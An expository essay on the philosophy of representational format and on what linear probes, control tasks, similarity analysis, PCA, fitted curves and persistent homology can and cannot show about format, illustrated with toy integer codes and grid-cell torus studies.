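# What neural activation geometry reveals about the format of internal representations

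## What a representational format is

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many small steps of arithmetic. Its basic element is the unit, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

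For a given input, the activations of one layer form an ordered list of numbers called the activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on graph paper and three specify a point in a room, this vector specifies a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A layer with four thousand units has an activation space with four thousand axes, where distances and angles follow the same formulas as in two or three dimensions. Neuroscientists describe brain activity in the same way, using the firing rates of neurons in place of activations.

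Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and much of the work on the geometry of language models studies points in its space.

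Suppose a network's activations for the numbers from 1 to 100 lie in order along a curve. The network may then represent numbers roughly as a thermometer represents temperatures, with some quantity that increases as the number does. That is a claim about format, and whether the curve supports it depends on what a format is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Content, vehicle and format

A representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries that content. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, add that the only properties of a state that belong to the vehicle are those to which the system using it is sensitive. On a paper map, the printed shapes and colours belong to the vehicle, but the type of paper does not. A voltage in a digital computer varies continuously, but the circuits respond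 only to whether it falls in the band for 0 or the band for 1, so the vehicle has just two values. By the same reasoning, if a difference between two activation vectors has no effect on any later layer, it is not a difference between vehicles.

Writing on neural networks often doesn't clearly distinguish vehicle from content. For example, the essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* observes that "feature" sometimes means a direction in activation space (a vehicle) and sometimes a property of the input (a content).

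The format of a representation is the way it carries its content, which affects which operations on it are easy or hard. Forty-seven pencil strokes, the digits "47" and a thermometer column standing at 47 can all represent the same number, but they make different operations easy.

| | Adding another number | Finding the larger of two | Telling odd from even | A small error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
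| Tally marks | Write the second row of strokes after the first | Pair off the strokes of the two rows | Pair off all 47 strokes | Losing a stroke gives 46 |
| Decimal digits | Add column by column and carry | Compare lengths, then digits from the left | Look at the last digit | Misreading a digit may give 97 |
| Thermometer column | Stack one height on the other | Hold the columns side by side | Measure to the nearest degree, then test the result | A slight slip gives 46.8 |

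Cognitive scientists appeal to format because of such differences in how much work a task takes. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani take an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who asked how female baboons keep track of a social order that ranks families, and individuals within each family. If a baboon stored the order as a list of sentence-like items ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z"), it would have to revise a long list after one change of rank. If it used something like a tree diagram, moving one branch would change all the relations at once. The tree hypothesis also fits what baboons cannot do, since an animal with a full sentence-like system should be able to use it in other tasks too.

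A simple format can carry complex content. In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that human linguistic abilities rely on "supralinear" formats of computation, while the transformer supports linear ones at best. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise the position as saying that language models can represent intricate causal and linguistic structures even though their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

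### Pictures, sentences and magnitudes

The usual test for a pictorial format is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's Picture Principle. As Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani word it in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, a picture of X represents X by having parts that depict parts of X. If you cut a photograph of a horse anywhere, each piece shows part of the horse or of the field behind it. A sentence about the horse has only certain meaningful parts, its words and phrases, and a cut in the wrong place leaves a fragment that stands for nothing. The parts of a picture also keep the spatial relations of the scene, so the horse's ear appears above its hoof. Psychologists long disputed whether human mental images have this format.

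A propositional format has discrete constituents that fill roles, and the same constituent can recur in many combinations. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea gives the example of "Layla runs" and "Layla sleeps", which share the constituent "Layla". "The nurse treats the doctor" and "the doctor treats the nurse" have the same constituents with their roles exchanged. The constituents are symbols in the strict sense that it only matters whether two of them are the same or different. The name "Pam" looks more like "Sam" than like "Zadie", but this implies nothing about the three people. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought requires a format of this kind.

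In an analogue format, a quantity of the vehicle rises or falls with the quantity it represents. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, contrasts two thermometers. When the temperature goes from 14 to 15 degrees, the liquid in one gets taller, while the display of the other changes from one pattern of digits to another, and neither pattern is greater than the other. Maley does not consider continuity essential, and counts a watch whose second hand moves in ticks as analogue. The tally marks in the table are also analogue by that standard, since more strokes stand for more things.

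### Structure-preserving mappings

We can describe both pictures and thermometers as mirroring what they represent, and we can define mirroring exactly. Let *X* be a set of things to represent, with a relation *R* among them, and let *Y* be a set of vehicles with a relation *S*. A function *f* from *X* to *Y* is a homomorphism if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds whenever *R*(*a*, *b*) holds. For the thermometer, *X* contains temperatures, *Y* contains heights, and the condition is that if *a* ≤ *b* then *f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*).

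An isomorphism must also pair the members of the two sets one to one, with none left over, and the relation must hold on one side exactly when it holds on the other. Maley explains why this is too strict. A thermometer that moves in steps of one centimetre between 0 and 100 has 101 heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees, so no one-to-one pairing exists. A homomorphism can map many temperatures to one height, which naturally accounts for resolution, the smallest difference that the vehicle can register.

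Maley states the thermometer condition with <, but the stepped thermometer requires ≤ because 20.2 and 20.4 degrees may share a height. Even with ≤, a strictly greater height always represents a strictly greater temperature, which is what the user needs.

However, homomorphisms are easy to construct. Maley assigns 0 °C to 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm, then invents a relation among heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The scrambled assignment now meets the definition of preserving structure. To rule this out, Maley admits only relations that magnitudes have by nature, such as being taller or warmer. Anyone with a few thousand points in activation space and a free choice of relations can invent a homomorphism in the same way.

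### Where the difference between formats lies

Some accounts define a representation's format by its content. Christopher Peacocke treats analogue representations as those that represent magnitudes. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) object in *The Structure of Analog Representation* that a digital clock and a clock with hands represent the same times of day in different formats. Other accounts define format by whether the vehicle that carries the content comes in discrete types or varies by degrees. Lee and colleagues offer the counterexample of a spy who taps out Morse code on a desk and a geologist who taps out the rhythm of an earthquake. The taps may be indistinguishable, but the spy's are symbolic and the geologist's are analogue.

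They conclude that format lies in the rule behind the mapping between vehicles and contents. Their most telling example is a thermometer whose heights someone has matched to temperatures by drawing lots, with every height landing on its ordinary temperature by luck. The pairs are identical to those of a normal thermometer, but only the normal one is analogue, because only it uses the rule "taller means warmer".

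Lee and colleagues also treat format as a matter of degree. They define *mirroring* as the share of a system that remains after removing the fewest vehicles and contents needed to leave an isomorphism. For example, a map might use 100 shades of red for 100 population densities, in order except that the two darkest are swapped. Removing one shade and one density leaves an isomorphism, so the map scores 0.99. A single vehicle can also be a hybrid. If a thermometer's column has three colours for clear, cloudy and overcast skies, its height represents temperature in an analogue way and its colour represents the sky symbolically.

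The lucky thermometer raises a difficulty for applying this inside a network, where no maker has laid down a rule and no user consults one. The nearest equivalent to such a rule is how later processing treats the vehicles. A system that works from a list fails on values missing from the list, while one that works from a rule still handles them correctly. Shea gives the example of honeybees, whose waggle dance signals the distance to nectar by the number of waggles. Bees could respond aptly to a dance for 400 metres even if no nectar had ever turned up at that distance.

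### The computational account

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani explain format mainly in terms of processing. They object that the older debate takes its intuitions from public representations such as photographs, maps and written sentences. Those depend on conventions and interpreters, whereas inside a brain or a network one mechanism merely responds to another. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani therefore define format by two kinds of limit on the vehicles, without mentioning pictures or words.

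*Inner constraints* are limits on the values a vehicle can take, namely how many dimensions it can vary along and which values on each dimension make a difference to the computation. *Outer constraints* are limits that vehicles place on one another, as when a high value of one makes a low value of another impossible or unlikely. In a toy action figure, for example, how many positions an arm can take is an inner constraint, and whether moving one leg moves the other is an outer one. Together, the two make up the system's *computational profile*, which determines the transformations available to it. On this account, a format is just a computational profile. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani count this as a version of the vehicle view, even though the vehicle's physical make-up doesn't affect its format, so neurons and silicon with the same profile share a format.

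Their main example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is at a particular spot. Many writers call the place cells a cognitive map. A cell for one spot tends to activate cells for nearby spots, whether or not the animal is moving, so the pattern of co-activation corresponds to the arrangement of the spots. The arrangement of the cells in the tissue does not. The format, described without reference to what the cells represent, is a "partially connected stochastic array" of vehicles A to N. The inner constraints are that each vehicle can take one of several values, where a value is a class of firing rates that later processes treat alike. The outer constraints are that if one vehicle has a high value, certain others will take medium to high values with certain probabilities.

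Such an array suits any task that involves points in a space of relations, and there is evidence that the system is also used for "distances" between abstract concepts. This is one reason Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani reject the label "map". They also reject it because the array, unlike a paper map, has no spatial layout and involves an element of chance.

On Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's account, profiles can differ in many ways and by small degrees, and how finely to sort them depends on what one wants to explain. There may therefore be no clear answer to whether a representation is pictorial or propositional. They accept this, and keep the familiar labels as rough starting points that researchers can refine or discard.

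### Relations that do some work

In a structural representation, as usually defined, relations among vehicles represent relations among things, the way distances on a map represent distances on the ground. In a 2026 exchange, Maley and the philosopher Fintan Mallory disagreed about whether this is a separate kind of representation.

Maley argues that structural and analogue representation are the same kind of representation. A thermometer varies along one dimension, whereas a grey photograph has two dimensions of position and a grey level at each position. Moving left on the photograph corresponds to moving left in the scene, and darker grey corresponds to less light. A map has the positions without the grey levels. The primary visual cortex also fits this description, since neighbouring neurons there respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Maley includes place cells too, arguing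 that nearby cells represent nearby locations. If "nearby" refers to anatomy, this conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's description, but the example can still work if it refers to how strongly the cells co-activate.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, agrees with Maley about homomorphism, since there is no good reason to forbid two vehicles with the same content, but he does not accept the identity. Vehicles may mirror their contents in any number of dimensions, but the relations between the vehicles represent nothing until some computation acts on those relations. Adding dimensions along which a medium varies does not necessarily add operations that are sensitive to them.

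Shea had already drawn finer distinctions. In a *nominal* system, similarity between vehicles means nothing. Paul Revere's signal was one lantern for a British attack by land and two for an attack by sea, but the numbers could have been swapped. In an *organised* system, such as the bee dance, similar vehicles carry similar contents according to one systematic rule. The dance is still not a structural representation, because no bee ever compares two dances. The same holds for a neuron that adds two numbers by firing at the sum of two other neurons' rates. The computation relies on the orderly relation between rates and numbers, but the relation between the two input rates represents nothing. Place cells do provide a structural representation. When an animal plans a route, chains of place cells fire in sequence, and the brain selects the shortest path by selecting the shortest chain. The activation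 of one cell by another represents that the two places are close, and later processing uses this relation.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Maley wants to classify representations first and ask about the computations afterwards, and he agrees that preserved relations are valuable because mechanisms can exploit them. Still, Shea and Mallory's preferred classification is more useful for reading activations, because a correspondence can exist without being used. Maley reports a suggestion by Marc Artiga that the orderly layout of the visual cortex might be a side effect of how the brain saves energy during development, with no role in later processing. A correspondence also doesn't determine which domain is represented, since one arrangement of vehicles will match many different domains. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in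 Large Language Models?*, takes up that problem for models trained only on text.

Mallory thinks that transformers are unusually well equipped to exploit relations between activations. To compare two token positions, the attention mechanism computes a query, *W<sub>Q</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, from the vector *x<sub>i</sub>* at one position and a key, *W<sub>K</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, from the vector *x<sub>j</sub>* at the other. The dot product of the query and key, which grows as they align, governs how much information flows from position *j* to position *i*. The relation between two activations therefore directly affects later computation. Mallory argues that older recurrent networks, which compress all previous input into one hidden vector, have no such operation.

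This is a good argument that transformers can have structural representations, but it does not cover every pattern that a researcher might find. The learned matrices *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* discard most directions of the residual stream, so two vectors may lie far apart without this affecting the comparison. Much of the evidence about geometry also comes from separate runs. A researcher feeds in "Monday", then "Tuesday", and plots the two points together, but the two activations were never present in the network at the same time. An orderly plot of this kind is evidence of organisation, but showing structural representation would require a case in which both vectors are present at once and the output depends on how they are related.

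### The geometry to expect

Activation space discards the physical layout of the units, because reordering the axes leaves every distance between points unchanged. One would therefore expect a pictorial format to appear there as groups of axes that each respond to a different part of the scene. A change in the top left corner of an image would move the image's point along the axes in one group and leave its coordinates on the other axes unchanged. Information about which groups represent neighbouring parts would have to come from elsewhere, such as correlations between their activations over many images.

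In an analogue format, activations should lie along a curve in order of the values they represent, so that noise turns a value into one of its neighbours. Two independent magnitudes would give a surface, and a cyclic quantity, such as compass direction, would give a closed loop. If numbers are instead represented by decimal digits, with a separate axis for each digit in each place and activation 1 when the digit is present and 0 otherwise, then 47 is equally far from 48, 42 and 97, at a distance of √2. The consecutive numbers 39 and 40 are farther apart, at a distance of 2, because they differ in both digits.

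The sign of a propositional format would be that the same change in a sentence always produces the same displacement. Replacing "runs" with "sleeps" should move the point by the same amount in the same direction whoever the subject is. Adding the constituents' vectors is not enough, because the vectors for "nurse", "treats" and "doctor" have the same sum whether the nurse treats the doctor or the doctor treats the nurse. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for this reason that research on feature vectors is incomplete until someone explains how networks combine them into relations. One solution is to give a constituent a different vector in each role. Continuous vectors can still encode symbolic structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy (2026) replaced the process by which networks generate their vectors with an equation that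 builds a symbolic structure, and the networks' behaviour remained largely the same.

Isolated symbols would show up as clusters. Shea describes a layer where later processing divides the activation space into ten regions, responding differently to each region but the same way to all points within a region. Each region is then a symbol, however its points are scattered. A representation can also mix symbolic and analogue formats. Clusters might stand for individual people, while their order along one direction stands for how dominant each person is. If later layers depend on that direction, the same point is both a symbol for the person and an analogue representation of their rank.

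## What probes, similarity matrices and manifold fits measure

We can compare the methods on an invented example where we know the format in advance. Suppose a network represents the integers from 0 to 7. In a magnitude code, one unit's activation equals the number. In a binary code, three units hold the number's binary digits, so 3 is (0, 1, 1) and 4 is (1, 0, 0). In a one-hot code, there are eight units, one per integer, and only the current number's unit is active, with activation 1. The magnitude code is analogue, the binary code builds numbers from reusable digits, and the one-hot code uses an unrelated symbol for each number. We want to know how well someone could identify the code from the activations alone.

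### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. For a numerical property, the probe computes

*ŷ* = **w** · **h** + *b*,

where **h** is the activation vector, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training finds the weights and constant that minimise the squared error over a set of examples. If the property is a category, such as a word's part of speech, the probe computes softmax(*A***h** + **b**). The matrix *A* gives each category a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

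A linear probe decodes the number perfectly from all three codes, with a weight of 1 for the magnitude code, weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the binary code, and weights of 0 to 7 for the one-hot code. Its success therefore doesn't show which code the network uses.

We learn more by leaving some numbers out of training. Suppose the probe trains only on 0, 1, 2 and 4. With the magnitude code, it gets the other four numbers right. It also gets them right with the binary code, because 0 fixes the constant and 1, 2 and 4 fix the weights of the digits, so 7 comes out as 4 + 2 + 1. With the one-hot code it fails, because the unit for 7 was never active in training and its weight could be anything. This test again distinguishes a rule from a list, but it still can't distinguish magnitudes from digits.

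We can separate those codes by probing for other properties. A linear probe can read whether a number is odd from the binary code, where the last digit encodes it, and from the one-hot code. It can't do so from the magnitude code, because a threshold on one activation can only cut the number line in one place. Of the 256 ways to sort the eight integers into a "yes" group and a "no" group, a linear probe can reproduce 16 from the magnitude code, 104 from the binary code and all 256 from the one-hot code. The failures of linear probes are therefore at least as informative about format as their successes.

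### Control tasks

Since a probe on the one-hot code can learn any labelling, its success may reflect only its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read 45 part-of-speech tags from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

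A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%), but it learned 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

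Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than the first layer, but had a higher selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't look like language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its control tag never changes. The best model for the control task memorises every word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words, so selectivity compares grammar with a rather artificial alternative. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a description length, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including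 the bits needed to describe the probe. For our integers, the description has to specify one weight with the magnitude code and eight with the one-hot code.

Researchers still use control tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the property is easier to extract than arbitrary labels. But selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the property or what format the representation has. If the control task assigned random values to the eight integers, probes on both the magnitude and binary codes would generally fail to predict those values, so both codes would count as selective for number.

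### Dissimilarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between activation vectors. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it in three steps. The researcher first records the activation pattern for each input, then computes a dissimilarity for every pair of patterns and puts the results in a matrix. One option is the Euclidean distance,

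*d<sub>ij</sub>* = √ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*h<sub>ik</sub>* − *h<sub>jk</sub>*)²,

where *h<sub>ik</sub>* is the activation of unit *k* for input *i*. Neuroscientists often use 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns instead, which disregards the overall level of activity. In the third step, the researcher correlates the entries of this matrix with those of another matrix. The second matrix may come from another network, a brain region, people's similarity judgements or a hypothesis. Nobody has to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, so RSA can compare systems as different as a monkey and a computer program.

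Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend a rank correlation when there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two sets of distances. A rank correlation replaces each distance with its rank from smallest to largest. To test significance, the researcher shuffles the input labels many times and checks how often a shuffled matrix gives a correlation as high as the real one. Shuffling the distances individually would be a mistake because they aren't independent. With eight inputs there are 28 distances, and each input contributes to seven of them. Eight labels have 40,320 possible orders. For the magnitude code, only the true order and its reverse correlate perfectly with numerical difference, so the *p*-value is 2/40,320, or about 0.00005.

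The three codes give different distances. The numbers 3 and 4 are 1 apart in the magnitude code and √3 apart in the binary code, since they differ in all three binary digits. 0 and 4 are 4 apart in the magnitude code and 1 apart in the binary code. In the one-hot code, every pair is √2 apart. The Pearson correlation between the 28 distances and the numerical differences is 1 for the magnitude code and about 0.36 for the binary code. It is undefined for the one-hot code because the distances don't vary.

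Stretching the three binary axes by factors of 4, 2 and 1 makes the first digit 0 or 4, the second 0 or 2, and the third 0 or 1. The code still consists of three digits with two values each. Every linear probe still works once we adjust its weights, and the probe for the number now just adds the three activations. But the Pearson correlation between distance and numerical difference rises from about 0.36 to about 0.68, although 3 and 4 are still as far apart as 0 and 7.

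| | Magnitude | Binary | Stretched binary | One-hot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe weights for the number | 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 to 7 |
| Yes-or-no sortings a linear probe can reproduce, of 256 | 16 | 104 | 104 | 256 |
| Distance from 3 to 4 | 1 | 1.73 | 4.58 | 1.41 |
| Distance from 0 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Pearson correlation with numerical difference | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 | undefined |
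| Rank correlation with numerical difference | 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | undefined |

Comparing rival hypotheses is safer than testing only one, but it can still favor the wrong one. The distances in the stretched code have a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with those of the magnitude code and only 0.62 with those of the plain binary code, even though the binary hypothesis is the right one. Rank correlations favor the binary code, by 0.81 to 0.61. Another solution is to adjust the hypothesis to fit the data. Khaligh-Razavi, Henriksson and colleagues distinguish "fixed" RSA, which takes a model's features as they are, from a version that first fits a linear transformation of them. With adjustable axes, the binary hypothesis would match the stretched code exactly. But a more flexible hypothesis matches more things, so the researcher has to test the fitted version on new inputs.

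### What each method ignores

Reordering the axes, or rotating, reflecting or shifting all the points together, leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so RSA based on these distances cannot detect such changes. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains this using tuning curves, which describe how each neuron's activity depends on the stimulus. The tuning curves determine the geometry, but very different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. If we rotated the cube formed by the binary code, each unit would respond to a mixture of digits, but the dissimilarity matrix would not change.

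This is harmless as long as later layers compute weighted sums, because they can undo the rotation. It matters when a function acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative activations to zero. Such a function could produce a useful result from the original digits but a different one from the rotated digits. We can't tell from the matrix which units are available to such a function.

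Probes miss more of the geometry. Suppose we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix *M*, which may rotate, stretch or shear the space. If the old probe had weights **w**, a new probe with weights (*M*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>**w** gives exactly the same outputs. This is strictly true only if training doesn't penalise large weights, since stretching an axis lets a probe use a smaller weight for it. A probe can therefore show that a property is linearly readable, but not how far apart the network places two values of that property.

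Whether stretching is a real change in the representation depends partly on noise. In the brain, the same stimulus produces slightly different activity each time. Kriegeskorte and Wei want distances to reflect how well the activity discriminates between two stimuli. When the noise is larger in some directions than in others, they use the Mahalanobis distance,

*d* = √ [(**f**<sub>*i*</sub> − **f**<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (**f**<sub>*i*</sub> − **f**<sub>*j*</sub>)],

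where **f**<sub>*i*</sub> is the average response to stimulus *i* and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise stretches along with the binary digits, this distance remains the same. If the noise stays as it was, the first digit becomes much harder to misread, which is a real difference.

An artificial network usually gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so there is no noise to set a scale for distances. Researchers often use plain Euclidean distance anyway. Measuring how strongly later layers respond to a change in each direction would justify a choice of scale, but neither probes nor dissimilarity matrices do this.

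### Whether geometry captures format

Kriegeskorte and Kievit claim that the geometry of a representation captures both the information it carries and the format of that information. Their argument depends on whether a property is *explicit*, meaning that a later neuron can read it immediately, for instance as a weighted sum of its inputs. The retina contains all the visual information that the rest of the brain will ever have about an object, including its category, but no simple readout can extract the category from the retina. A linear readout can extract it from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, because the format of the information has changed.

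Decoding and geometry can lead to different conclusions. In a brain-scanning study of colour vision, classifiers decoded colours most accurately from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But distances between activity patterns matched perceived colour similarities in V4, a later area, and not in V1 to V3. Someone relying on decoding accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong area as the basis of perceived colour.

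There is an algebraic reason why distances carry this information. After shifting the points so that their average is at the origin, we can compute the dot product of any two of them from the distances alone:

*g<sub>ij</sub>* = −½ (*d<sub>ij</sub>*² − *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>* + *m*),

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the mean squared distance from point *i* to all the points, including itself, and *m* is the mean over all pairs. The dot products fix the arrangement of the points up to a rotation or reflection, and hence everything that a linear probe could output for them. The counts of 16, 104 and 256 in our example all follow from the dissimilarity matrices. If format is a matter of which operations are easy, and the operation in question is a linear readout, Kriegeskorte and Kievit are right.

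In practice, researchers usually reduce the similarity matrix to one correlation, and a moderate correlation is compatible with several formats. *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* (Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, 2018) uses simulations to show a similar problem with encoding models, which predict brain activity from features of the stimulus. Neuroscientists had often concluded from successful predictions that the brain represents stimuli in terms of those features.

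In one simulation, Popov and colleagues used the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli. They treated each number's 17-digit binary form as its "brain activity", with each digit representing one measured location in the brain. They then described each number by its five decimal digits and fitted a linear regression from these to the binary digits, using 90% of the numbers. For each of the remaining test numbers, they ranked the true patterns of all the test numbers by similarity to the predicted pattern. On average, the correct pattern was more similar than 70% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Decimal features predicted a code that contains no decimal digits because the two systems are systematically related. For example, the highest binary digit is 1 only for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so it depends heavily on the first decimal digit.

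In another simulation, Popov and colleagues decoded one system for specifying colours from another. One system, used by computer screens, specifies a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. The other uses hue, saturation and brightness, with hue running round a circle. The two systems have different geometries and their axes mean different things, but the decoding was highly accurate. The difference in format was evident from systematic errors, but not from the overall accuracy.

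These results count most directly against inferring a format from successful prediction. They are less damaging to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, whose point about V1 was that decoding can succeed where the geometry differs. But the stretched binary code shows that RSA has the same kind of problem, since a set of digits can correlate well with a hypothesis about magnitudes. Kriegeskorte and Kievit acknowledge something similar when they call it "a low bar" to show that a model explains a significant part of the data, because many quite different models may do so. They want researchers to compare models and report how much each leaves unexplained. Popov and colleagues recommend much the same, along with plotting the errors and testing whether shifts of attention change the representation as the hypothesis predicts. Comparisons between systems also have problems. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic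 similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note contradictory findings from comparisons of primate vision with deep networks.

### Principal components and fitted curves

Researchers often call a smooth curve or surface in activation space a manifold. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that neuroscientists use the term loosely. Real data are a noisy, often sparse cloud of points, and the manifold is a structure the researcher assumes underlies the cloud.

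The most common first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. For the magnitude code, one component accounts for all the variance. The binary code has three equal components, and the one-hot code has seven. After stretching, the three binary components account for about 76%, 19% and 5% of the variance. A researcher who plotted only the first would see two clumps, 0 to 3 and 4 to 7, and might conclude that the network only distinguishes small numbers from large ones. The plot would leave out the 5% component, which encodes whether a number is odd or even.

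*Representation biases* (2025) argues that PCA, regression and RSA all depend on the assumption that variance equals importance. In its example, a network learns to answer an easy question about an image (is it a circle?) and one that requires combining two features (is it either yellow or checkered, but not both?). The two answers can influence the activations to very different degrees, even though the network needs both for its tasks.

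PCA also only finds flat spaces. As Chung and Abbott explain, if the data lie on a curved two-dimensional surface, PCA will find the higher-dimensional flat space that contains it, while non-linear methods can find the surface itself. For a curve, the researcher can fit a spline, which is a chain of smooth segments, and measure the distance between two points along it:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = ∫<sub>*a*</sub><sup>*b*</sup> ‖**f**′(θ)‖ dθ.

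Here **f**(θ) is the point on the curve for the value θ, and ‖**f**′(θ)‖ is how fast the point moves as θ changes. Distance along the curve can differ greatly from straight-line distance. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated a representation of a quantity as a curve of fixed length, first straight, then bent, then folded back on itself. Neighbouring values were equally easy to distinguish in all three cases. But folding brought distant values close together, so noise could cause one to be mistaken for another, and the activity carried less information overall.

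We can draw a curve through any points in any order, so a fitted curve needs its own check. If we join the eight one-hot points in numerical order with straight lines, each step is √2 long, and distance along the path is exactly proportional to numerical difference. But the one-hot code has no order, and the path's order comes only from how we joined the points. We can detect this by fitting the curve without one of the numbers. If we leave out 3, the unit for 3 is inactive everywhere on the curve, so the curve misses the true point by more than 1. With the magnitude code, the line through the other numbers passes exactly through the point for 3.

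### Holes, and the torus in grid cells

Some properties of a manifold's shape don't depend on exact distances. A closed loop, for example, remains a loop under any stretching or bending that doesn't cut it or glue parts of it together. Topology is the study of such properties, and persistent homology is a method for finding them in a cloud of points.

The method places a ball around every point and gradually increases the radius of all the balls. The balls start out separate and merge as they grow, sometimes leaving holes that fill in at a larger radius. With our binary code, the balls sit on the corners of a cube and touch along its edges at a radius of 0.5, which creates five independent loops. At about 0.71 they cover the faces and fill in the loops, leaving a hollow inside, and at about 0.87 they fill the hollow. The method draws a bar for each component, loop or hollow, running from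 the radius where it appears to the radius where it disappears. Long bars suggest real structure, and short ones often come from noise or sparse sampling.

The best-known use of this method in neuroscience is on grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Unlike a place cell, a grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which the cells' patterns have the same spacing but different positions. If an animal moves one grid spacing along an axis of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. Since this happens in two independent directions, the possible states of the module should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

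Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this prediction in three rats. They recorded thousands of cells with silicon probes and identified six modules. In one module, they recorded 149 pure grid cells (those not also tuned to direction), so the activity at each moment was a point in a 149-dimensional space. They used PCA to reduce the data to six dimensions. A further reduction to three gave a picture that looked like a torus, but they based their test on the six-dimensional data.

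A torus has one connected component, two independent loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one hollow. Gardner and colleagues found a long bar for each of these four features in all six modules while the rats explored an open box. The bars were longer than any from 1,000 control runs in which they randomly shifted each cell's spikes in time. As the rat moved, the point moved smoothly over the torus. In five of the six modules, position on the torus explained the cells' activity better than the rat's position in the box did.

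They then put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the cells' regular firing patterns. The torus remained, and cells kept roughly the same positions on it. The average distance between a cell's positions in the two environments was 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees when they shuffled the cells. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. The module that lacked it in both phases had only 72 recorded cells, which may have been too few to detect it.

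The sleep results are important because a shape in activation space can reflect a shape in the inputs. A sleeping rat's location doesn't change, so the torus must come at least partly from the network itself. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* supports this with head-fixed mice that could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel. Their grid cells still showed the two-dimensional torus. The cause of the torus is less clear. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) uses real data and a simple model to show that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in its appearance.

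The torus is good evidence for an analogue format that repeats in two directions, since nearby states correspond to nearby places. But the four bars don't prove that the shape is a torus, because a sphere with two separate loops attached would give the same count. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the count is enough to identify a torus if the shape is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and is orientable, which rules out one-sided surfaces such as the Klein bottle.

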